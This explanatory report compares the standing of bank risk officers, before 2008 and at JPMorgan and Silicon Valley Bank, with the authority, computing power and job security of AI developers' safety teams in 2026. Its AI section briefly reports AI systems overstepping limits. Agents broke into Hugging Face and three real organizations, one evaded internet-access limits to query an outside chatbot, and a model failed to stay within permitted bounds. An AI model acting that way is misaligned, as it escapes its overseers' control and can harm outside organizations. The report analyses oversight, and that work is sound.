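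The choice of banks also matters, because the researchers selected them by their size at the end of 2007, so the long comparison leaves out banks that had failed or been bought earlier. Washington Mutual, one of the largest failures of 2008, is missing too. The researchers repeated the main analysis after adding ten investment banks and similar firms, including Lehman, Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs. Firms with a higher index still had better share returns in the crisis and smaller falls on their worst days.

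### Seven banks whose risk officers answered to the board

Many people propose protecting risk officers by having them report to the board rather than to the chief executive. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) comes closest to testing this. It follows the share prices of 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in the sample lost 38% of its value.

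Banks with a CRO on the executive board (the top management team) did no better than others once the researchers allowed for size and other characteristics. Neither did banks that simply had a risk committee.

Only the larger banks published enough detail for the researchers to examine reporting lines, which reduced the sample to 85 banks. In that group, returns were about 24 percentage points higher than at comparable banks when the CRO reported to the board, and about 28 points lower when the CRO reported to the chief executive. Profits followed the same pattern, which remained after the researchers controlled for how far each bank's shares had fallen in the 1998 crisis, a rough measure of a lasting appetite for risk.

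The size of the 52-point difference over 18 months means very little, because only seven of the 85 banks had a CRO who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of those six had done 60 points better, the average for its group would have risen by ten points. The researchers also had no equivalent of the peer test that Ellul and Yerramilli used, and they say that no valid one was available. The direction of the result is consistent with what happened to Cathcart and to Paul Moore at HBOS, who both reported to executives.

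In the sample of 85, having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting a year was associated with returns about five points higher. On these figures, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year before the bank did better than one with no committee. The average committee met about four times. This agrees with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with active oversight by directors tended to lose less.

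The two studies seem to conflict over directors' experience. A bank scores higher on the Risk Management Index if an independent director on its risk committee has worked in finance. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more current or former bankers and insurers on the whole board did worse. Both results could be right, since one experienced person may improve a risk committee while a board full of bankers may encourage more lending. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis, boards pushed banks to maximize shareholders' wealth and accepted risks that later turned out badly.

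Keys and colleagues looked at individual mortgages instead of share prices. Their 2009 article, which Ellul and Yerramilli summarize, measured a risk manager's power by his or her share of the total pay of a lender's five best-paid executives. Where that share was higher, borrowers defaulted less often on the lender's mortgages. This evidence is useful because defaults are closer to a risk officer's work than share prices are. It has the same weakness, though, because a careful lender might pay its risk manager well and also turn away weak borrowers for other reasons.

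### What the more successful firms did

The Senior Supervisors Group compared firms by asking about their practices, in a review that seven agencies began in autumn 2007 (New York Fed, *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices*, 2008). The practices associated with better results had little to do with the risk officer's rank. The more successful firms shared information well, valued their own holdings more rigorously, and managed their cash, capital and total assets effectively (Hedge Fund Law Report, *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices*).

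The differences between firms mattered most in three businesses: creating and holding CDOs, where UBS and Merrill Lynch lost so much; lending to heavily indebted companies; and running off-balance-sheet vehicles, separate entities that borrowed short-term to buy longer-term assets. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in May 2008 that some firms' senior managers had not realized that such vehicles added to their subprime exposure. A CRO with a veto would not have helped a firm much without knowing about the vehicles.

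The review covered firms that did better and worse in the same market, which an inquiry into a single failure cannot do. But the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged whose practices were good. A firm that changed its assumptions quickly in 2006 looks alert because house prices fell, but it might have looked erratic if they had kept rising.

Goldman Sachs was one firm that acted early. Its chief financial officer, David Viniar, recalled what happened in the New York Times article that quoted David Einhorn on VaR. In December 2006, Goldman's mortgage business lost money for ten days in a row. The losses were small, but Goldman compared its profits and losses with its risk models every day, and they no longer matched. Viniar called a meeting of about 15 people, including risk managers and the heads of trading desks, and they spent about three hours reviewing the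 firm's positions. The traders thought the market would get worse, and the group decided to reduce the firm's exposure by selling some mortgage securities and hedging others.

The people at that meeting needed prices accurate enough to reveal a small loss, and someone senior who would treat the loss as a reason to look closer. They didn't need to predict the crisis. At UBS and Merrill, risk officers and senior managers lacked that kind of price information.

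Still, Goldman is a poor example of a risk officer stopping a profitable desk. The chief financial officer called the meeting, the desk was already losing money, and the traders agreed with the decision. Over the following year they made large profits by betting against mortgages, so the bank didn't have to give up profit to be cautious. The story is also well known because the decision worked out.

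The measures that protected Goldman did not necessarily protect anyone else. The Senate subcommittee that investigated Washington Mutual also criticized Goldman for selling mortgage securities to clients while betting that such securities would fall. In 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle a regulator's charge that it had misled investors in one CDO. The statistical studies measure losses to a bank and its shareholders, not to its customers, so a bank that passes its risks to a customer in time counts as a success.

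### How often were risk officers wrong?

None of the studies above counts warnings, accurate or not. Inquiries into failed banks cannot provide that count, because investigators start with a loss and look for people who predicted it. They have no reason to look for an officer who predicted disaster in a business that then did well for ten years.

Looking for warnings after a collapse also makes them seem clearer than they were. A large bank produces thousands of emails and reports about risk, and it is easy to pick out the few that match what happened. People's accounts of their own warnings can also broaden over time, as Moore's did.

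Ellul and Yerramilli found that, outside 2007 and 2008, banks with stronger risk functions earned slightly more. A score one standard deviation higher on the index went with extra income of about 0.14% of assets, or $140 million a year for a bank with $100 billion in assets. This is indirect evidence that powerful risk officers didn't regularly block good business for no reason, which should have lowered profits. The result is only marginally significant, and well-managed banks may have both better risk officers and better profits. Still, it counts against the idea that strong risk functions were expensive, at least at the level of caution these banks practiced.

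A proper count would have to use records made before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could take several years of a bank's risk committee minutes, list every objection, and record what the risk officer expected to go wrong, by when and how badly. They would also need to include banks that did well and trades nobody objected to, since an officer who misses most disasters is not much use even if his few warnings are accurate.

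Refused trades are harder to judge because the bank does not see directly what it would have earned or lost. Sometimes the borrower's later history shows this, as it did for the sugar company that Bank E turned down. A researcher could check the later history of every borrower a bank refused, including those that went on to repay another lender.

A risk officer's warning is not proved wrong just because the disaster does not happen. An officer who gives a trade a 10% chance of a ruinous loss should expect no such loss nine times out of ten. A fair test compares how often losses occur with how often the officer said they would, which requires many warnings with stated probabilities. Most of the warnings in the earlier cases did not include a probability.

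## Have the rules made since 2008 protected risk officers in later booms?

Regulators have given CROs higher rank and better access to directors since 2008, but there is little evidence that this has helped them stop profitable business. In early 2012, a trading office at JPMorgan Chase broke its risk limits hundreds of times while a new model halved its measured risk. In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank broke a limit, responded by changing an assumption in its model, and spent about eight months without a CRO. Both banks had measurements that showed the danger, but the new rules do more to protect a CRO's position than to stop a bank from changing or ignoring such measurements.

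### What each rule is meant to prevent

| Rule | Main requirement | Sidelining it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's enhanced prudential standards, 2014 | A risk committee of the board, and a CRO who reports to it | Executives keep the CRO's warnings from directors |
| Basel Committee's governance principles, 2015 | The board or its risk committee approves the CRO's dismissal | The chief executive fires the CRO alone |
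| Britain's Senior Managers Regime, 2016 | A named executive answers for each area of the bank, including risk | Executives ignore an objection and nobody is responsible |
| Deferred bonuses | Senior staff wait years for part of their bonuses and can lose it | Traders fight limits because they keep their bonuses after a loss |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers may not punish staff for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing | The bank dismisses or demotes the officer |

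The Federal Reserve has the most detailed rule on the CRO. It appears in *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* on eCFR, the American government's online code of regulations, and applies to companies with at least $100 billion of assets. The risk committee must deal only with risk management. Its chair must be an outsider who has not worked for the company in the previous three years, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The CRO reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and must tell the committee about emerging risks. The CRO's pay must be consistent with assessing risk objectively. Holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion of assets face the same conditions on the CRO's reporting line and pay, under a section that CustomsMobile reprints.

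If this rule had applied to Washington Mutual, Ronald Cathcart would have had a duty to report emerging losses to the directors, whatever the chief executive wanted. The chief executive could still have fired him, because the rule does not specify who may dismiss a CRO. It also sets no deadline for filling a vacancy.

The Basel Committee's principles call for board approval before a bank dismisses its chief risk officer, and for banks to give the risk function enough stature and resources. The principles have no legal force until a country adopts them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, had set a similar standard on dismissal for the larger ones in 2014. Board approval helps an officer only if the directors are willing to disagree with the chief executive. KPMG reported that HBOS's non-executive directors had openly criticized Paul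 Moore, so a board vote might not have saved him.

Under Britain's regime, regulators approve a bank's CRO before he or she takes the job. They can also fine senior managers, including the CRO, who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in their areas. An executive who overrules a risk officer therefore has a personal reason to record why, and the CRO has a reason to object in writing.

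Whistleblower laws protect people who report fraud or other breaches of the law. They do much less for an officer who warns that a lawful trade is too big, as most of the officers who raised concerns before 2008 did. The American protections also depend on whom the officer tells. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of 2010, covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An officer who objects only inside the bank has to rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

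In 2024 the Court made that older law easier to use, in a case that a former UBS strategist brought against the bank. It ruled that he had to prove only that his report contributed to his dismissal, not that UBS had meant to retaliate. But an appeals court overturned his jury verdict again in February 2025 because of the judge's instructions to the jury.

A British case tested both the country's whistleblower rules and its Senior Managers Regime. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430, and he kept his job. The fine shows that regulators can use the regime to penalise a chief executive, but the letter was not about stopping a profitable business, so the case does not show whether the rules protect risk officers who try to do that.

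### JPMorgan's broken limits

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios in London traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The portfolio lost $5.8 billion in the first half of 2012, and its losses for the year reached $6.2 billion, according to the *Final Notice* in which the FCA, the British regulator, fined the bank. JPMorgan also had to cut its reported income for the first quarter by $459 million.

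A task force of the bank's managers and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations both published reports on the losses in early 2013. The bank had lawsuits and regulators to worry about, but its report agrees on most of the facts about risk controls with that of the senators, who had the bank's emails and recorded calls. Those facts are therefore fairly secure.

In late 2011 the portfolio made about $400 million on a bet that an American company would go bankrupt. In the first three months of 2012, the traders increased its net face value from $51 billion to $157 billion. The task force found that no limit applied specifically to this portfolio, so the traders could triple its size without breaching a size limit. UBS had left the same gap in its CDO business.

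The CIO breached its office-wide limits and warning levels more than 330 times from January to April, according to the Senate subcommittee. In January it exceeded its VaR limit by enough to push the entire bank over the bank's own limit. Managers approved a temporary increase while they waited for a new VaR model, which the bank began using at the end of the month. The CIO's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions.

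Part of this fall came from an arithmetic mistake. To measure how much a default rate had changed, the modeler meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the two-point change should have been divided by 5%, giving 40%. The spreadsheet divided it by 10%, giving 20%. Every change therefore looked half as large as it was. JPMorgan dropped the model in May.

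JPMorgan's modelers thought the old model overstated the risk. But the timing was poor, because the desk was over its limit and stood to gain from the change. The new model's developer worked in the CIO, and the traders had pressed for quick approval. A cautious risk officer would have kept the old limit until someone outside the CIO had explained why the risk estimate had halved.

The CIO's risk officers were badly placed to insist on this. Their head answered in practice to Ina Drew, who ran the office and was responsible for its profits. In January 2012 the CIO got its own CRO, who had worked mainly in trading. The CIO's risk committee had met only three times in 2011, and its regular attendees all worked in the CIO. The office's finance chief reported secondarily to the bank's chief financial officer, but the finance staff didn't take the problem to senior management or the board either.

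A calculation that JPMorgan used for its capital requirements gave a much better warning. In late February, it indicated that the portfolio could lose more than $6 billion in a year. People in the CIO dismissed the result as "garbage". The eventual loss was almost the same size, though this was partly luck, and a single loss cannot prove that the estimate was right. But the people in the CIO were wrong to reject the number before anyone had worked out why it was so high.

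There is little sign that JPMorgan punished a risk officer for objecting. As at UBS, the officers mostly didn't insist, though at JPMorgan they had many more alerts to act on. The task force concluded that the CIO's risk function lacked the people and the structure to be a real check on the traders. It also said that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

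JPMorgan's losses raise doubt about how much the Federal Reserve's rule would have helped, though they came two years before the rule was adopted and so are not evidence that it failed. JPMorgan had the second-highest score on Ellul and Yerramilli's index of risk functions before the crisis, but still left one profitable office with weak risk officers. The rule sets a reporting line for the CRO of the whole company. For risk officers further down, it requires only that the company have processes to ensure the independence of the risk function.

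Supervisors had noticed the CIO years earlier. The Federal Reserve's inspector general examined how they had handled it (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014; main findings reprinted by beSpacific). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York planned to examine the office's trading in 2008 and its governance and risk management in 2010. A separate Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination in 2009. The New York Fed did not discuss the risks behind these plans with the OCC, which supervised the bank that the CIO was part of.

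On 14 January 2013, after the loss, the Federal Reserve and the OCC imposed consent orders, which are binding agreements to correct the faults. JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the changes matched what its own two reviews had recommended, and that some were already in place. The bank also recovered more than $100 million of pay from people in the CIO and halved Dimon's pay for 2012. The possibility of losing their pay had not made the traders cut the position in time.

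### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank is a better test, because it failed while the new rules were in force. It served technology start-ups, which deposited large sums during the boom of 2020 and 2021. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose quickly in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

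In 2019 the Federal Reserve reduced several requirements for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size, but it kept the requirement to have a CRO. The bank's CRO stopped serving in April 2022, and a successor was not in place until around the end of the year. The bank told shareholders that it had begun discussing a transition with her in early 2022. Her departure shows that a bank can lack the required officer during the most dangerous months in its history. It is not evidence that the bank got rid of a critic, because no public record shows that she had objected to the bonds.

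The vacancy probably did not cause the failure. The bank had broken its limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it had a CRO. In April 2022, the month the CRO stepped down, it dealt with the problem by changing how it modeled deposits.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds and $100 billion of low-interest deposits. If rates rise by two percentage points, the bonds lose about $10 billion in value, but the deposits become more valuable to the bank because it pays well below the market rate for them. If the bank assumes that customers will leave their deposits for two years, that advantage is worth about $4 billion and the bank's net loss is $6 billion. If it assumes four years, the advantage is worth about $8 billion and the net loss is $2 billion. Changing the assumption may therefore bring the bank within its limit, even though its bonds and deposits are the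 same.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind, assuming on weak evidence that customers would keep their deposits there longer. The assumption failed when the bank most needed it to be right. Start-ups were already spending their savings, and most of the money on deposit was uninsured, which gave the customers who held it good reason to withdraw it quickly.

The bank also failed its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, and had no workable plan for raising more, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, which reports on the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The same review found that the bank managed its interest-rate risk "with a focus on short-run profits" and removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose. Senior managers' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. The Federal Reserve's rule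 requires a company to have processes that link risk management to its pay structure, but among executives it sets specific pay terms only for the CRO.

Supervisors could have made up for a weak risk function. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had done too little to make the bank fix those they found. They did not issue a formal finding on its interest-rate risk until November 2022. Like many risk officers, the supervisors put their concerns in writing but did not force the bank to change course.

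Experts disagree about why. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, led the review and blamed the 2019 rule changes and a shift towards less assertive supervision, according to KQED. Barr had taken over from the official who oversaw those changes, so the conclusion was convenient for him. But he was also criticizing his own institution, and he did not claim that tougher rules would have saved the bank. According to a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), such rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

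The Federal Reserve's inspector general was harder on the supervisory staff. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, notes that he blamed the rule changes only for the period when Silicon Valley Bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets, and did not blame a less assertive supervisory culture. Banks benefit from a reading that blames staff rather than light rules. Either way, the bank was already legally required to have a CRO and an independent risk committee. Supervisors did not need a new rule to demand that it fill the CRO post or justify its assumptions about deposits.

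### Rank and power after the reforms

Requiring every large bank to have a CRO changed less than it might seem, because nearly all the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample already had one by 2007. CROs were losing rank at the time, and the Federal Reserve's rule does not require banks to give them high rank or high pay. It also requires the risk committee to meet only once a quarter, which is no more often than the average committee met before the crisis and less often than Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's estimates support.

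The direct reporting line to the risk committee is a bigger change, because few of the banks studied had disclosed one before the crisis. But once every large bank must have one, researchers can no longer compare large banks with and without it. They would need to look at CROs' pay, how long they stayed in the job and what happened after they objected. Such evidence is scarce and does not establish that CROs gained lasting influence.

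The evidence on risk committees is better. Stulz and three co-authors, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), found that setting up a committee did not reduce an American bank's risk on average. They do not regard this as a failure, because they think a good committee makes sure the bank takes the amount of risk that suits its shareholders, which may be more than before. If they are right, a CRO can have a real say and still approve most of what the desks want.

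Despite these failures, CROs may have prevented some losses since 2008. A trade that a CRO quietly refused would not appear in an inquiry into a failed bank, and the banks that avoided Silicon Valley Bank's mistake may have had risk officers who insisted on shorter bonds. But the failures show that a bank can have the right posts and committees and still ignore what it knows. Credit Suisse lost billions of dollars on the investment firm Archegos in 2021 after large, persistent limit breaches, as BNN Bloomberg reported. Several of the bank's units were supposed to monitor such risks, according to Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021).

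### Looser rules since 2025

As of 10 July 2026, the text of the main American rule on CROs and risk committees had not been amended since 2019, and the Basel Committee still lists its 2015 principles as current. But regulators have loosened, or proposed to loosen, much of the related regulation. In late 2025 the OCC proposed to exempt all but the largest national banks from standards that, among other things, require the board to approve a CRO's dismissal. In July 2025 the British government and regulators proposed a lighter Senior Managers Regime, in which fewer appointments would need approval in advance.

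In October 2025 British regulators also cut the time that the most senior bankers must wait for their full bonuses from as much as eight years to four. For a desk with a 5% chance of a disastrous loss each year, the chance of such a loss during the wait falls from 34% to 19%, so a manager who understood the danger would be more likely to keep the money. The regulators wanted London to compete better for bankers. A very long wait also has a drawback, since people may discount a distant bonus so heavily that it hardly affects what they do.

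In late 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus more on material financial risks and less on banks' procedures and paperwork. This could hurt risk officers, because a vacant post or a committee that rarely meets can look like a procedural fault until the bank loses money. But it could also help. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors wrote many findings about governance before they issued one about interest rates, and an examiner who had started with the bonds might have found the changed assumption sooner.

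## What authority, resources and job security do AI safety teams have?

AI developers delayed, paused or cancelled several of their models in 2026, while their revenue was growing quickly. They rarely disclosed who made these decisions, and no public evidence shows a safety team stopping a model against executives' wishes. In 2023, OpenAI promised one safety team a fifth of its computing power, but reportedly never delivered it. It has since broken up several safety teams, mostly by moving their staff to other work. In October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, who believe their advocacy was the reason, which OpenAI denies.

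Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, partly because so many of its current and former employees have spoken to journalists. Outsiders know much less about the safety teams at Meta and xAI, so the record does not prove that OpenAI treats safety staff worse than its competitors do.

Safety staff also do different jobs. Some test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some work on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Others write the system cards in which a company publishes its test results. The testers' work bears most directly on whether a model is safe to release.

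### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what safeguards a model needs, given its abilities, before training or release continues. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. When the company revised it in April 2025, Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, described who applied it. A committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group judged which safeguards each model needed. A board committee called the Safety and Security Committee made recommendations to the full board on critical decisions. Under the 2025 text, the company's leaders could approve or reject the employees' recommendations, so the employees could advise against a release but not block it. The board committee oversaw the leaders.

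The board committee has become more independent of management. Sam Altman, the chief executive, originally sat on it along with five senior employees. He left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The employees' committee is harder for outsiders to assess because the revised framework did not name its members.

In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model's hacking ability appeared to have reached the highest danger level in the company's safety framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, and Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities. The framework seems to have changed the terms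 of the release but not prevented it.

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks. In September an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would suspend all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models.

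The best evidence that safety tests can stop a product came at the end of September. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* also says OpenAI cited safety concerns.

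Giving up that launch was probably expensive. OpenAI was preparing to go public at a valuation of perhaps $1 trillion, and its annualized revenue had reached about $40 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Executives who didn't care about the test results could have released the model anyway. But the reports don't identify who recommended shelving it, or whether anyone senior wanted to release it. If all the executives agreed, the decision shows that they took the tests seriously, but not what a safety team could have done if they hadn't.

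The shelving also did not delay OpenAI for long. Mowshowitz's weekly commentary *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the models released by 19 November. Whether that model passed the tests its predecessor failed matters more than the length of the delay.

Meta has claimed similar restraint. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. As at OpenAI, a delay that the chief executive supports is little evidence of whether his safety staff could impose one.

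### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

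Anthropic expressed a similar view in the October prospectus for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the document to mean that the company will let in outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. There is a reasonable case for slowing down only together, since a pause by a careful developer may make a disaster more likely if it lets a careless one take the lead.

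But the change weakens the position of Anthropic's safety staff. Under the old rule, staff who thought the safeguards inadequate could point to a public promise. They may now also have to show that the company is far enough ahead of its competitors to pause, a commercial question they are poorly placed to answer.

Anthropic still paused some work after dropping the pledge. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and had stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. The pause is evidence that a developer may stop risky work without having promised to. But it was a much smaller step than halting a model's development, and the company was responding to harm that had already happened.

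Critics consider the rewrite part of a wider retreat. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* describes a statement in which more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety commitments. The Center organized the statement, so it is promoting its own campaign in the newsletter. The signatures do not show whether Anthropic's safety staff opposed the change or asked for it.

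Staff who lose an argument with Anthropic's leaders have few people to appeal to. The company's seven founders will keep control after it goes public, and public shareholders will have no say in how it is run, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to hold it to its public mission, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement could also protect safety staff, because shareholders who want faster growth cannot force the founders to release a model, but it depends heavily on the founders' judgment.

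### Outsiders who can look inside

Developers have begun to let in outside evaluators, who don't depend on the company for promotion. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, work in its offices for six days. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems.

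Both companies kept some control over what the evaluators learn or publish. Anthropic told its employees not to share details of its models' designs, which it considered likely to leak. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Such access can make it harder to hide a warning from the public, but these accounts don't show that the evaluators have the power to stop a release.

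Governments could have the power to halt a model's training, but Anthropic has circulated a draft federal law that would make that power hard to use. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for more pressure on AI companies, describes the leaked text in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. The federal government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case, took it to one court in Washington and proved that the danger was imminent. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin thinks that in practice Anthropic would mostly decide for itself when to stop.

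He also sees why Anthropic might want such limits. Trump administration officials have been hostile to the company and could use a broad power to punish it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft at length, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded the company could have handled it better. The company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

### Computing power, staff and time

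Alignment researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with the teams that build products. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to make smarter-than-human AI systems safe. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got what OpenAI had promised. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

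OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had at the time, so even if it had kept the promise, the safety team's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew. If a company with 100 units of computing power sets aside 20 for safety and then expands to 1,000, those 20 units are only 2% of the total. A promise of 20% of all future computing power would have given the team 200 units.

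Developers publish few figures on safety staff, and those they do publish rarely measure the same thing. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This figure does not show how many people test Anthropic's models or work on alignment, because a fast-growing software company needs reliable systems and good privacy controls whether or not its products are dangerous. The transfer was still a real sacrifice for the product teams, and better security does reduce danger, since thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model.

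Testers also need time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson questioned whether the description was fair and said the company's practices were still "really rigorous". That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not among the most advanced. Google had also not yet published a safety report on its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

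David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, also worried about the pace. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, an average of one every three and a half months. In an article for The Atlantic, he described "perpetual sprints" and an approach that finds problems after release, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

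Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that new models could develop so quickly that it might not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not an admission that Anthropic's testers are short of time now.

### Teams that OpenAI broke up or moved

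| Team | Remit | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Making AI systems smarter than people safe | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left | Reorganization after departures, one of them in protest |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AI as capable as people | OpenAI moved its work to other departments in October 2024 | Reorganization after its leader resigned |
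| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission to benefit humanity | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams by February 2026 | Reorganization |
| Safety systems | Model behavior, safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities | OpenAI put safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, and their head left | Reorganization; his reasons are unclear |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and ways to contain them | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI split it up at the end of July 2026 | Reorganization; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

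When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, left the company, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, said when he left that neither OpenAI nor any of its main competitors was ready for AGI. He gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

Mission Alignment had a different job. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group that promoted the company's mission, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor. The team's end is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI tests its models properly. The company gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist, and he left later in the year.

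OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization affected the people who test its models. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the newly named vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Heidecke does not appear to have protested publicly, so his departure is weak evidence of a dispute.

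Chen's argument is sensible, since testers who join a project early can prevent problems that they would otherwise find a week before launch. Critics reply that a team inside the research organization has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both views may be right, because a manager responsible for both research and safety can settle conflicts between them quickly, but people outside may never hear about the cases where the safety team was overruled.

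Google did roughly the opposite in 2026, when it decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats. Critics have objected both when a company moved safety staff closer to its researchers and when one moved them further away. Neither move proves that a company is sidelining its safety staff, which depends more on whether they can still see the models early and whether anyone must listen to them.

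The dispute over Preparedness is partly about whether the change amounts to disbanding the team. The Financial Times said OpenAI had shut the team down and given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for subjects such as biology and hacking. After The Next Web repeated this without asking for comment, OpenAI told it, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong leaders for each subject, all reporting to Jain. It did not dispute that the work sat within existing teams. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together.

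Nobody appears to have lost a job in that change. A single team can also become a place where warnings pile up and nobody acts on them. But biological and hacking risks can combine in one model, so someone has to judge the overall risk. Jain could do that if all the specialists report to her and she has the time and the standing to oppose a launch.

Preparedness had already been unstable for years. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 and moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to become, in his words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said at the time that it had spread the work across several teams. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, and about five months later he moved to studying self-improving AI. None of the three moves looks like a punishment,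 but a head who stays for a few months has little time to build the influence needed to stop a launch. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power.

### Resignations and ordinary turnover

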